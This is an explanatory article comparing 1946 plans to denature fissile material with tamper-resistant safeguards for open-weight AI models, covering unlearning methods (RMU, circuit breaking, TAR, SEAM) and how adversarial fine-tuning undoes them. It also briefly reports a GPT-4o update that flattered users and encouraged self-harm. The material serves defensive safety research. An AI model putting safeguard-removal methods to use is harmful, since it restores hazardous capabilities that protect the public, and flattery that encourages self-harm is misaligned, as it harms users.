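# Is there an AI equivalent of denatured fissile material?

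## What denaturing meant in 1946 and what an AI equivalent would have to do

In nuclear policy, denaturing means adding an isotope, called the denaturant, to fissile material so that the material can still fuel a reactor but is hard to make into a bomb. Fissile materials, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium, can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Isotopes are variants of a chemical element that differ in their nuclear behaviour. An American government committee proposed denaturing in March 1946 as part of a plan for international control of atomic energy. The committee hoped that nations could then share reactor fuel widely without also sharing material for bombs.

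Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Many developers also publish models for anyone to download and alter. An AI equivalent of denaturing would keep most of the benefit of such sharing while putting the dangerous uses out of reach.

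### The problem of 1946

At the end of the Second World War, only the United States had atomic bombs. In December 1945 it agreed with the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and in January 1946 the US government formed a committee to draft a plan for control. Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, led the committee. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was the lead technical adviser and the plan's primary author, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by the laboratory.

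*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) described the development of atomic energy for power and for bombs as "interchangeable and interdependent" over much of their course. A treaty that banned bombs and left everything else in national hands would therefore depend on good faith, and the committee did not believe that inspection alone could make up for that. Nor could the United States keep the technology to itself, because the committee expected the American monopoly to erode within five to twenty years.

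One option was to put an international body in charge of the whole field of atomic energy. The committee thought this would disrupt industry's practices and cause irritation and suspicion, and that it might eventually weaken support for the security plan. So the committee looked for a part of the field that nations and private firms could run themselves, and denaturing made that part larger.

### Safe and dangerous activities

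The plan centred on an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own and run all dangerous atomic activities. Nations would keep control of all other atomic activities, under licence and with light inspection.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Section II, Chapter V) called an activity dangerous if it solved, or could with small changes solve, any one of three problems facing a bomb-maker: getting the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning these into weapons. Even a uranium mine was dangerous by this definition. A safe activity needed little supervision and could not physically contribute to a weapon, whatever its operators intended. The condition about intentions made the idea attractive because, if it held, nobody would have to trust the operator.

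The committee claimed that denatured uranium-235 and plutonium could be used in power reactors, in research reactors and in the production of radioactive tracers with "no essential loss" of effectiveness. It also claimed that no method then known would make an effective explosive from the material while the denaturant stayed in, and it doubted that anyone would find one without a very large scientific effort. It recognized that the denaturant could be removed, but only with complex installations and considerable engineering skill. These installations would be smaller than the wartime plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, where the United States had made its uranium-235 and plutonium, but still substantial.

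The committee also considered quantity. It proposed to treat an installation as safe if its material was denatured and there was too little of it for a bomb, provided the installation did not itself produce much fissile material. An installation that met only one of those two conditions might be treated as safe with some supervision. One that used or made large amounts of material without a denaturant was dangerous.

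These rules left a good deal open to nations and firms. Scientists and doctors could use radioactive tracers with no limits on grounds of safety. Universities could run small reactors on denatured fuel. The committee also included power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts running on denatured fuel, which it admitted were a more marginal case. Such a reactor would hold a significant amount of material, so the committee wanted a design with no room for extra uranium or thorium, from which an operator could breed new fissile material. The reactor would then only burn up the fissile material it already had.

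The committee estimated that a government that diverted this power reactor's fuel might take two or three years to make a small number of weapons. It would have to shut the reactor down, remove radioactive waste from the fuel, separate the denaturant and set up weapons plants, and these steps would be hard to miss. Denaturing therefore offered delay and warning, and the committee never described it as a permanent barrier.

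Denatured fuel could also be made only in plants that the committee classed as dangerous. For every kilowatt that a safe reactor generated, a dangerous reactor would have to generate about one kilowatt while making the fuel, so roughly half of atomic power would remain an international monopoly if atomic power grew large. The committee therefore concluded that no programme of atomic energy could rely throughout on safeguards that worked regardless of the operators' motives. Such safeguards became possible for some activities only after an international body had taken charge of the others.

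*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the Authority own all the uranium and thorium it mined and all the fissile material it made. It would lease denatured material to licensed users and keep control of the fuel after delivery, with the lease giving its staff a right of access to the reactor. The committee was firm that the line between safe and dangerous would move. The Authority would also do its own research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn if a new discovery made a supposedly safe material dangerous.

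### The scientists' correction

Some of the public thought denaturing was more than this. Time magazine called the passage on it the "heart & soul" of the plan and told readers that the plan's effectiveness depended on denaturing. Few people could judge whether that was true, because the technical facts were secret.

Major General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, called together a group of its leading scientists to clear the matter up. Twelve of them signed a statement, which the Department of State (1946) released on 9 April, twelve days after it had published the committee's work. The signers included Hans Bethe, Arthur Compton, Oppenheimer and Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium. The signers, most of whom knew the plan from the inside, still expected denaturing to "play a helpful part" within it.

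They first explained why denaturing was possible. The properties that make a material a good explosive are partly different from those that make it a good fuel, so an additive can spoil it as an explosive more than as a fuel. Because the additive is an isotope with the same chemistry as the material around it, ordinary chemical processing cannot remove it. Removing it requires a separation plant of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, though a smaller one.

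The scientists estimated that building such a plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take between one and three years, or some months if a plant already existed. They concluded that it would be unwise to count on denaturing for a delay of as much as a year unless there was reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. They wrote that a system of control based on denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety.

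The committee's delay of two or three years therefore depends on the holder's equipment as well as on the fuel. The same denatured uranium is years away from a bomb in a country with no separation plant and perhaps months away in a country that has hidden one, and nobody can tell the two cases apart by examining the uranium.

The scientists were also more cautious than the committee about how useful denaturing would be. They said the denaturant affected each material differently, in peaceful uses as well as in weapons, and that precise estimates would require more experience with reactors and their economics. In some cases, the denaturant would make a weapon much less effective without ruling it out. Their caution proved justified, as denaturing partly worked for uranium and failed for plutonium. The Authority was never created, because the Soviet Union rejected the revised plan that the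 United States presented to the United Nations.

### Four tests

The four tests below are this reference's own attempt, based on the two texts, to state what would have had to be true for denatured fuel to serve its purpose. Neither the committee nor the scientists drew up such a list.

1. Undoing the safeguard is slow, costly and visible. The committee relied on all three. Its power reactors counted as safe because diversion would take years, would demand large plants and rare skills, and would be conspicuous enough to warn other nations. For AI the corresponding measures are the time, money, data and expertise that someone needs to restore what the developer blocked, and whether anyone would notice the attempt.

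2. Usefulness survives. A denaturant that ruined reactor fuel would have been pointless, hence the claim of no essential loss. An AI safeguard has to leave the model good for the work people wanted it for, including work close to the dangerous subject, such as medicine next to biological weapons.

3. Nobody else supplies the unsafeguarded thing. The committee took comfort from the fact that atomic energy needed uranium. Had it been possible to get the same energy from clay or iron, the problem would have been vastly harder. Under the plan the Authority would own the world's uranium, and any mine that somebody else ran would be a danger signal in itself. The AI version asks whether a person who finds one model safeguarded can get an equally capable one elsewhere without the safeguard.

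4. Others can check that the safeguard is there. Nations had to be able to rely on each other's fuel being denatured and on each other's reactors being of the approved design, and the Authority's leases gave its staff the access to confirm both. The scientists' statement extends the requirement to the means of removal, since their one-year warning turned on plants that nobody knew about. With AI, an outsider would need some way to confirm that a model has the safeguard its developer describes and that the safeguard works.

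A safeguard could pass these tests without being permanent. The 1946 texts set a standard of one to three years' delay, with warning, under an international body that could use the time. A safeguard that caused a similar delay could be worth having even if it were far from perfect. But the tests depend on one another. If an unsafeguarded substitute is freely available, it hardly matters how long the safeguard would take to undo.

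The 1946 plan drew its safety partly from the fuel and partly from custody, so an account that covers only the isotope is incomplete. The fuel was supposed to stay useful after denaturing, and the denaturant was supposed to be slow to remove. Custody is safety that depends on who holds a thing rather than how it is made. The Authority would own the mines and hold the leases, which would rule out other suppliers and make checking possible.

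Tests based on uranium may not carry over to software. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the standard objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and private firms do much of the development. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts for describing a problem, and finding that a nuclear measure would not work for AI is also useful. The four tests rely only on this looser kind of comparison. They do not assume that an AI denaturant exists, and if a candidate fails because software differs from uranium, the failure is still informative.

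### Models, weights and release

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral put on the download site Hugging Face in October 2026, has a trillion parameters, the more general term for such numbers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

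In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, a developer runs an enormous body of text and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Models pick up most of their core knowledge at this stage. Developers count the data in tokens, units of text that are often parts of words, and a large model is trained on trillions of them. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

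Fine-tuning is further training of a model after pretraining, on a smaller dataset and with far less computing. Developers use it to turn a raw model into a helpful assistant and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Other people use it to adapt a model to legal drafting, medical notes or a minority language. Someone can also use it to undo a safeguard, which is called adversarial fine-tuning. The legitimate and illegitimate uses involve nearly the same activity, as the 1946 committee found with atomic energy.

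A developer can keep a finished model's weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model this way without handing over the weights. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight" and lets anyone download it, run it on their own machines and modify it. "Open source" properly implies that the training code and data are released too, under a licence with few restrictions, though many people use the term for open-weight models.

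More than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) had open weights in 2025, according to *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The most capable recent examples include Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared with the best proprietary models in December 2026. An AI denaturant would have to preserve the usefulness of open weights, which let researchers study a model closely, let people with little money build on work they could never have paid for, and let users keep sensitive data on their own computers.

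A developer has much more control over a model after release if it keeps the weights. It controls every point of access, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, and can add filters that block harmful requests. It can also watch for misuse and withdraw a model that turns out badly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, learned that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, because a company can stop distributing weights but cannot recall the copies.

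Filters outside the model don't help once the weights are public, because a user can run the model without the filters. Casper and colleagues therefore leave them off their list of safeguards specific to open-weight models. An AI denaturant has to be built into the weights, unless the provider keeps the weights private.

### Four candidates

The closest candidate for an AI equivalent of the denaturing isotope is a tamper-resistant safeguard, which a developer builds into the weights before publishing them. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort someone who has the weights needs to undo a safeguard. The developer trains the model to refuse or fail at dangerous tasks, and makes this behavior hard to change through later fine-tuning. Users receive the full weights with the safeguard built in, just as they would receive denatured fuel with the isotope mixed in.

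Another approach is to remove the hazardous knowledge. Pretraining data filtering removes documents on a hazardous subject from the training data, with the aim of producing a model that never learned the subject. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen body of knowledge. The parallel with denaturing is looser here, because denaturing added something to the fuel and left the fissile material in place. But both methods aim, as denaturing did, for something that people can hold and use freely and that does not readily serve the dangerous purpose.

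In a capability-limited release, the developer publishes a model after deliberately holding back or reducing particular abilities, which can be skills as well as knowledge. For instance, a developer might release a model that is good at ordinary programming but leave out the training that would make it good at breaking into computer systems. The closest parallel in the 1946 plan is the rule that allowed amounts of material too small for anyone to do much harm with.

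The remaining candidate is structured access, in which people use the model through a controlled service while the provider keeps the weights. In one version, trusted access, the provider places fewer restrictions on users it has vetted, such as biologists at a known laboratory, than on the public. Casper and colleagues also discuss staged deployment, in which a developer first grants partial access, watches what people do with the model, and then decides whether to publish the weights. Even without the weights, however, a developer can reproduce some of the model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, a process called distillation. Structured access doesn't change the model itself. Its safety depends on custody, and its counterpart in 1946 is the Authority's lease.

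## Why denaturing failed for plutonium and partly worked for uranium

The 1946 plan claimed that nobody could make an effective bomb from denatured fuel without removing the denaturant, and that removing it would be slow and hard to hide. The first claim proved false for plutonium. A bomb-maker could leave the denaturant in, so the difficulty of removing it hardly mattered. Uranium's denaturant still has to be removed, and governments still rely on that, but removal has become much cheaper and easier to conceal.

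### Plutonium and its unwanted isotope

Reactors make plutonium when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. At first they make mostly plutonium-239, the isotope bomb-makers want. Some of this absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which builds up the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. The US government now calls plutonium weapon-grade if less than 7% of it is plutonium-240, fuel-grade from 7% to just under 19%, and reactor-grade from 19% upwards. Power reactors running economically produce reactor-grade plutonium.

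Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split spontaneously and release neutrons, which can start a bomb's chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (Jones 2018) traces the idea of denatured plutonium to this problem at Los Alamos. In 1944 the laboratory tested the first reactor-made plutonium, found far more stray neutrons than it had planned for, and had to abandon one of its bomb designs. After the war, plutonium-240 looked like a natural denaturant because it had the same chemistry as the rest of the plutonium and had already made one bomb design unworkable.

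But Los Alamos had a different design working within a year, so the episode also showed that a new design could make an unsuitable material usable. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes, reports that several of the plan's scientific advisers knew in 1946 of further improvements that might overcome the problem. Los Alamos had considered these improvements before its first test but thought them too risky for the first bombs. American tests in the late 1940s proved that they worked. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had conceded that developments "in principle" possible might one day make denatured material usable, and for plutonium they did so within a few years.

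In 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear device underground in Nevada using plutonium that it described as reactor-grade, which Britain had supplied under a defence agreement. It disclosed the test in July 1977 and gave more details in 1994. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* reports that the test succeeded, with a yield below 20 kilotons. The department concluded from this and its other test data that weapons "can be constructed with reactor-grade plutonium". It also noted that such plutonium is significantly more radioactive, which complicates design, manufacture and storage and would require expensive remote-handling facilities to protect workers. Weapon-makers with a choice therefore have good reason to prefer weapon-grade plutonium.

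*Nuclear Weapons and Power-Reactor Plutonium*, a 1980 article in *Nature*, reached a similar conclusion from outside the government. It accepted that the unwanted isotopes could make a weapon weaker and less predictable, but argued that power-reactor plutonium might be so much easier to obtain, politically and economically, that this would outweigh the technical difficulty.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, works on the same assumption. Olli Heinonen, who used to run its inspections, writes in the foreword to Jones's book that the agency does not distinguish between grades of plutonium in its safeguards. Some people had proposed that the agency stop spending effort on reactor-grade material. Its staff consulted the nuclear-weapon states and rejected the idea.

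### The dissent

Alexander DeVolpi, a retired reactor physicist from Argonne National Laboratory, has argued against this view since the late 1970s. He proposed in a 2015 essay that a material counts as weapon material only if a state can manufacture a weapon from it, test the weapon and produce it for its arsenal. No state has publicly declared making warheads from reactor-grade plutonium. Many states have had large amounts of it for decades at almost no extra cost, yet the nuclear powers all paid to make better material. DeVolpi also notes that the United States has published the yields of many tests but not this one, and infers that the result was disappointing.

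Other critics doubt that the plutonium was reactor-grade. In 1962 American officials used that term for anything above 7% plutonium-240, and the Department of Energy has not said whether it meant the old definition or the current one. *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium...* (Jones, 2013) sets out the competing claims. John Carlson and colleagues at Australia's safeguards office thought the plutonium was fuel-grade. Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy head of the IAEA, put the plutonium-240 content at only 12%, citing an unnamed source. If they are right, there is no public record of anyone exploding what would now count as reactor-grade plutonium.

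Jones replies with circumstantial evidence. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its Hanford site to make plutonium with 20% plutonium-240. Fuel elements kept rupturing, and Hanford gave up after nearly two years, having reached 15%. If 15% had been enough, the Americans would have had no reason to get plutonium from Britain, which by mid-1962 could supply it at 20 to 23%. J. Carson Mark, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in 1993 that the test used the highest plutonium-240 content available. Jones concludes that the device very likely contained 20 to 23%.

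This is a good inference, though the composition is still secret. The official judgement doesn't depend on this one test, so the inference matters less. The department used the test to check how well it could predict weapons' performance, and Jones argues that plutonium at 15% would also have worked for that.

Jones also answers the point about arsenals. He argues that the established nuclear powers found weapon-grade plutonium easier to make at the time, whereas a country that now has a stock of separated reactor-grade plutonium might have to choose between using it and having no weapon. He reports that Sweden and Pakistan once planned weapons programmes around reactor-grade plutonium, although neither built weapons from it. Jones isn't neutral, since he belonged to the research team that pressed the US government to disclose the problem in 1976. Many of his opponents weren't neutral either,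 since they worked in an industry that wanted to recycle plutonium as fuel.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a weapon. DeVolpi asks whether a military would choose the material, while the 1946 plan depended on whether nations could safely hold it under light supervision. The two sides are close on the second question. DeVolpi writes that reactor-grade plutonium needs safeguards and protection "to the same standards as weapon-grade plutonium", and denaturing was meant to make that level of protection unnecessary.

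### Uranium and the 20% line

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapon designers want more than 90%. Natural uranium therefore already contains a denaturant, uranium-238. Low-enriched uranium, which has less than 20% uranium-235, is the form of denatured fuel that remains in use.

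The IAEA calls low-enriched uranium "indirect use" material because nobody can make a nuclear explosive from it without enriching it further or turning it into another element in a reactor. The agency's first safeguards glossary, published in 1980, classed uranium enriched to 20% or more as direct-use material (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*).

*On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces the 20% line to a 1954 memorandum. The Eisenhower administration wanted to export research reactors with fuel "of less than weapons grade", but nobody had officially defined weapons grade. Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a definition. He considered uranium enriched to 10% or less safe in any quantity. Between 10% and 20%, he would allow exports only if a country's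 total holdings stayed under a cap, because making a weapon from 20% material would take "the utmost ingenuity" but would not be impossible.

Hafstad set the limit as high as 20% to keep the reactors useful. At that level they would need 20 to 25% more uranium-235 than reactors running on weapon-grade fuel, which he did not consider a large sacrifice. The limit was a compromise between safety and performance, and like the 1946 plan, it restricted the quantity of material as well as its quality.

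The compromise did not last. Customers bought bigger reactors than Hafstad had expected, and a single one could reach the cap. In 1958 the United States gave up the 20% limit and began exporting weapon-grade uranium, and by 1978 it had shipped almost 18 tons. That year it started a programme to return research reactors to low-enriched fuel, and the programme restored the 20% limit but not the cap.

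Experts now disagree about whether 20% is low enough. Several planned power reactors would use tons of fuel enriched to just below that level. In 2024 Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman, Richard Garwin and others warned in *Science* about this fuel's weapons potential, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says uranium just under the limit poses the highest risk. The American Nuclear Society replied that making an explosive from the fuel would be highly complex, and for some fuel types impossible, and objected to the limit of 10 to 12% suggested in *Science*. Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear security agency, wrote in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (2025) that the agency was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies.

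Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) that some uranium-238 turns into plutonium while the fuel is in the reactor, and that a reprocessing plant can later separate this plutonium from the spent fuel. The isotope that makes fresh fuel safe is therefore also a source of plutonium, which can't be made safe by adding any isotope. The 1946 committee foresaw this and wanted power reactors with no room for extra uranium, but today's power reactors run on fuel that is about 95% uranium-238.

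### How much work it takes to undo the dilution

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. The calculation needs the mass of the product (P), the natural uranium fed in (F) and the depleted leftovers, called tails (T), along with the share of uranium-235 in each (p, f and t). Conservation of uranium gives the amount of feed:

F = P × (p − t) / (f − t), and T = F − P

A value function then assigns each kilogram a number according to how well sorted its isotopes are. The number is zero for an even mixture and rises as the uranium approaches either pure isotope:

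V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The separative work (W) is the total value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

W = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium at 0.711%, with tails at 0.3%, requires 218.2 kilograms of feed and leaves 217.2 kilograms of tails. The separative work is 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 units.

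The operator could enrich the uranium in two stages, pausing at the level used for reactor fuel. The table shows how many of the 193 units the operator would have used by then.

| Enrichment at the pause | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 90% | Units per kilogram | Units already spent | Share of all the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (power reactor fuel) | 21.4 | 6.2 | 133 | 69% |
| 20% (the limit for low-enriched uranium) | 4.6 | 38.3 | 174 | 90% |
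| 90% | 1 | 193 | 193 | 100% |

A rougher method, which compares the work per kilogram of uranium-235 and ignores what the second stage leaves in its tails, gives 65% and 89%. Holdren uses the fuller method in his published example. He finds that 71% of the work needed to reach 93% has already been done in 5% fuel, which matches the formula above. His total is 202 units rather than the formula's 200 because he rounds natural uranium to 0.7%.

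The early steps take most of the work because they handle most of the material. An operator has to process 218 kilograms at the start but fewer than five to go from 20% to 90%. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, which by Holdren's arithmetic takes 97% of the work of reaching 93%. Low-enriched uranium is thus much closer to weapon-grade than its percentage suggests. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives this as the reason enrichment plants are under such tight international supervision.

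The number of units is the same with any technology, but the time, the electricity and how easy the plant is to hide all vary. According to Nuclear Policy 101, a gaseous diffusion plant in the 1940s took a year or more to build and nearly another year to produce any weapon-grade uranium, and nobody could have hidden it. Diffusion uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit, according to the World Nuclear Association, while modern centrifuges use about 50. Switching to centrifuges cuts the electricity for the kilogram in the example from about 480,000 kilowatt-hours to under 10,000. Centrifuges are also economical in smaller plants, and every enrichment plant now operating uses them.

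Holdren calculates that supplying one large power reactor takes about 146,000 units of enrichment work a year, or some 2,900 modern centrifuges. Such a plant does 400 units a day, so in principle it could do the remaining 18 or so units on the example's 20% uranium in about an hour, not counting the time to rearrange its machines. A country with no plant would still face a long and difficult project. Lasers may shorten the delay again. Science & Global Security's *Editors' Note* (2016) describes a study by Ryan Snyder suggesting that a laser plant might need less space, energy and technical skill than a centrifuge plant with the same output.

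### Skill, secrecy and custody

The people who proposed denaturing judged it mainly by the methods of 1946, but the methods that weakened it were already known. Los Alamos had considered the better weapon designs and set them aside. Engineers had demonstrated the centrifuge in the 1940s and shelved it because diffusion was simpler. To test denaturing fairly, its proposers would have had to estimate what a competent group could do with those ideas in ten or twenty years. AI safeguards need the same kind of test, because a developer can measure only how much fine-tuning it takes to undo one with current methods, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can wait for an easier method.

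Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to see that denaturing had failed for plutonium. The US government did not officially reveal the plutonium-240 problem until 1961, and it classified Los Alamos's later work on whether the isotope spoiled a weapon. In 1970 Mark could only hint that people had "dangerously exaggerated" the idea.

Governments were meanwhile making decisions that depended on whether plutonium could be denatured. In 1974 France agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel, and in 1975 West Germany agreed to sell one to Brazil. German defenders of the Brazilian deal claimed that weapon-grade plutonium could contain at most 2% plutonium-240, although American weapon-grade plutonium had exceeded that since 1949. In 1976 Jones's team found two declassified memos from 1945 that contradicted the idea that plutonium could be denatured. By Jones's account,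 the US energy agency tried to reclassify the memos, failed, and then held its own briefings before the team could publish. At those briefings, the weapon designer Robert Selden called the concept of denatured plutonium "fallacious". France and West Germany never completed the sales, which Jones attributes partly to the disclosures.

Confusion persisted after the disclosures. In 1993 a British minister, Lady Chalker, told the House of Lords that reactor-grade plutonium was "not suitable" for weapons. The Foreign Office retracted this ten days later, saying she had been "improvising". The Department of Energy still withholds the yield and composition of the 1962 device because that information would help countries seeking weapons. This is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from settling the argument with DeVolpi. Hruby's agency has studied the newer fuels enriched to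 just below 20%, but those reports are also largely classified.

Denatured uranium worked best where someone also controlled the fuel or the means of enriching it. Relatively few suppliers run commercial enrichment plants, and some multinational ventures give their partners a share of the product but no access to the technology. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and takes it back after use, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have done under its leases. Iran used its own centrifuges to produce uranium enriched to 60%.

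Inspection has the same weak point the scientists identified in April 1946. Heinonen thinks the IAEA would probably notice if a country abruptly diverted a significant amount of spent fuel from a declared stock, but he calls finding secret plants its "Achilles heel". Low-enriched uranium can still be a useful safeguard because inspectors know where most of it is and few countries can enrich it. By contrast, a developer that publishes an AI model's weights does not know who holds the copies, and someone could undo the model's safeguards with ordinary commercial computers.

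## The case for removing or locking dangerous knowledge after training

A developer can change a model's weights as it likes until it publishes them, and then it loses control of the model. Some researchers want to treat a finished model once before release, so that it no longer helps with weapons and nobody can easily restore that help. Users would keep every other benefit of open weights.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) argue that a safeguard able to survive fine-tuning would keep a large language model's most dangerous knowledge from malicious users. It could also help developers meet their legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The safeguard would not have to be permanent. They assume that an attacker will not use a significant fraction of the computing that pretraining took, because anyone with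 that much could train a model without safeguards.

Adding a safeguard after training is also more practical for existing models, because filtering their pretraining data would require the developer to repeat the most expensive stage of development.

The usual safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests. A few steps of fine-tuning can undo it, where each step adjusts the model's weights once using a small batch of examples. Researchers have therefore tried to disrupt the dangerous knowledge itself or to make the safeguard hard to remove with further training.

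### Disrupting the model's internal signals

When a model reads text, each layer represents the text as a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method that disrupts the activations for hazardous text and leaves those for other text alone.

They also introduced the test that most of this research uses, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover biology (WMDP-Bio), chemistry and computer security. The questions test expert knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but not itself hazardous. Random guessing scores 25%.

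To apply RMU, a developer collects some hazardous text for the model to forget and some ordinary text for it to retain, then picks a random direction u and a strength c. Write h(x) for the activations at a chosen layer when the model reads a text x, and h₀(x) for the activations in an untouched copy of the model. The developer then fine-tunes the model to make the following total as small as possible:

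forget loss = average over hazardous text of ‖h(x) − c × u‖²

retain loss = average over ordinary text of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

total = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is small when every hazardous passage produces roughly the same meaningless signal, which the later layers cannot use. The retain loss is small when ordinary text produces the same activations as before. The number α sets the balance between the two losses. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) explains that RMU needs little compute because it adjusts only a small part of the network.

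Circuit breaking, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on similar lines. In its main form, called representation rerouting, the developer doesn't choose a target for the activations. The training only pushes them away from their original direction:

rerouting loss = average over hazardous text of max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x)))

The cosine is 1 when the new activations point the same way as the old ones and 0 when they are at right angles. Training stops lowering the cosine once it reaches 0. A retain loss again preserves the model's behavior on ordinary text.

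Both methods work well as long as nobody tampers with the model. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, RMU cut the WMDP-Bio score from 70.5% to 31.2%, while the general knowledge score fell only from 67.3% to 65.8%.

### Rehearsing the attack

RMU and circuit breaking make no provision for what someone might do to the weights later. Tamirisa and colleagues designed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) to fill that gap by rehearsing attacks during training:

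1. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as one that scrambles activations as RMU does.
2. It takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text, as an attacker would.
3. It measures how much the attack achieved, and works out how to change the original weights so that the same attack would have achieved less.
4. It makes that change, along with a correction that protects ordinary abilities, and then repeats the process hundreds of times with varied attacks.

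In symbols, with θ for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

λ₁ × average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked copy is still safe. L_retain is low when the model predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text stay close to their starting values. The two λs are weights that set the balance between safety and usefulness.

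The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. In 2023, Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models", using an older kind of language model, and trained them to make the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried that objective, the model learned to make the error spike in the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker then recovered quickly. Tamirisa's team instead rewarded uncertainty, with a loss that is lowest when the attacked copy's predictions for the next token of hazardous text are spread as evenly as possible. This blocked the simulated attacks from start to finish.

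A newer self-destructing method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the whole model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give its central term as

self-destruct loss = cos(∇L_harmful(θ), ∇L_benign(θ))

Each ∇L, or gradient, is the direction in weight space that most increases the model's error on one kind of text. Training pushes the two gradients to point in opposite directions, so fine-tuning the model to give better harmful answers makes it worse at everything else.

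In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues reported that attackers could not remove TAR "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They had tested it against 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The final version of the paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, changes "thousands" to "hundreds" and describes 26 attacks, which last 500 steps by default. The first abstract called tamper resistance "a tractable problem", while the final one says only that progress on it is possible.

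Even on the smaller claim, TAR was a large advance on RMU. Averaged over the 26 attacks, the RMU model's WMDP-Bio score climbed back to 64.9%, while the TAR model's reached only 35.2%. But the TAR model's score varied widely between attacks, staying at 30% or below after 18 of them and reaching 60% or more after four. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning, and expected that later work could easily fix this. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It helped much less when they used it to protect refusals instead of restricting knowledge. After tampering, the model complied with 63.9% of harmful test requests, against 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

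### What other groups found

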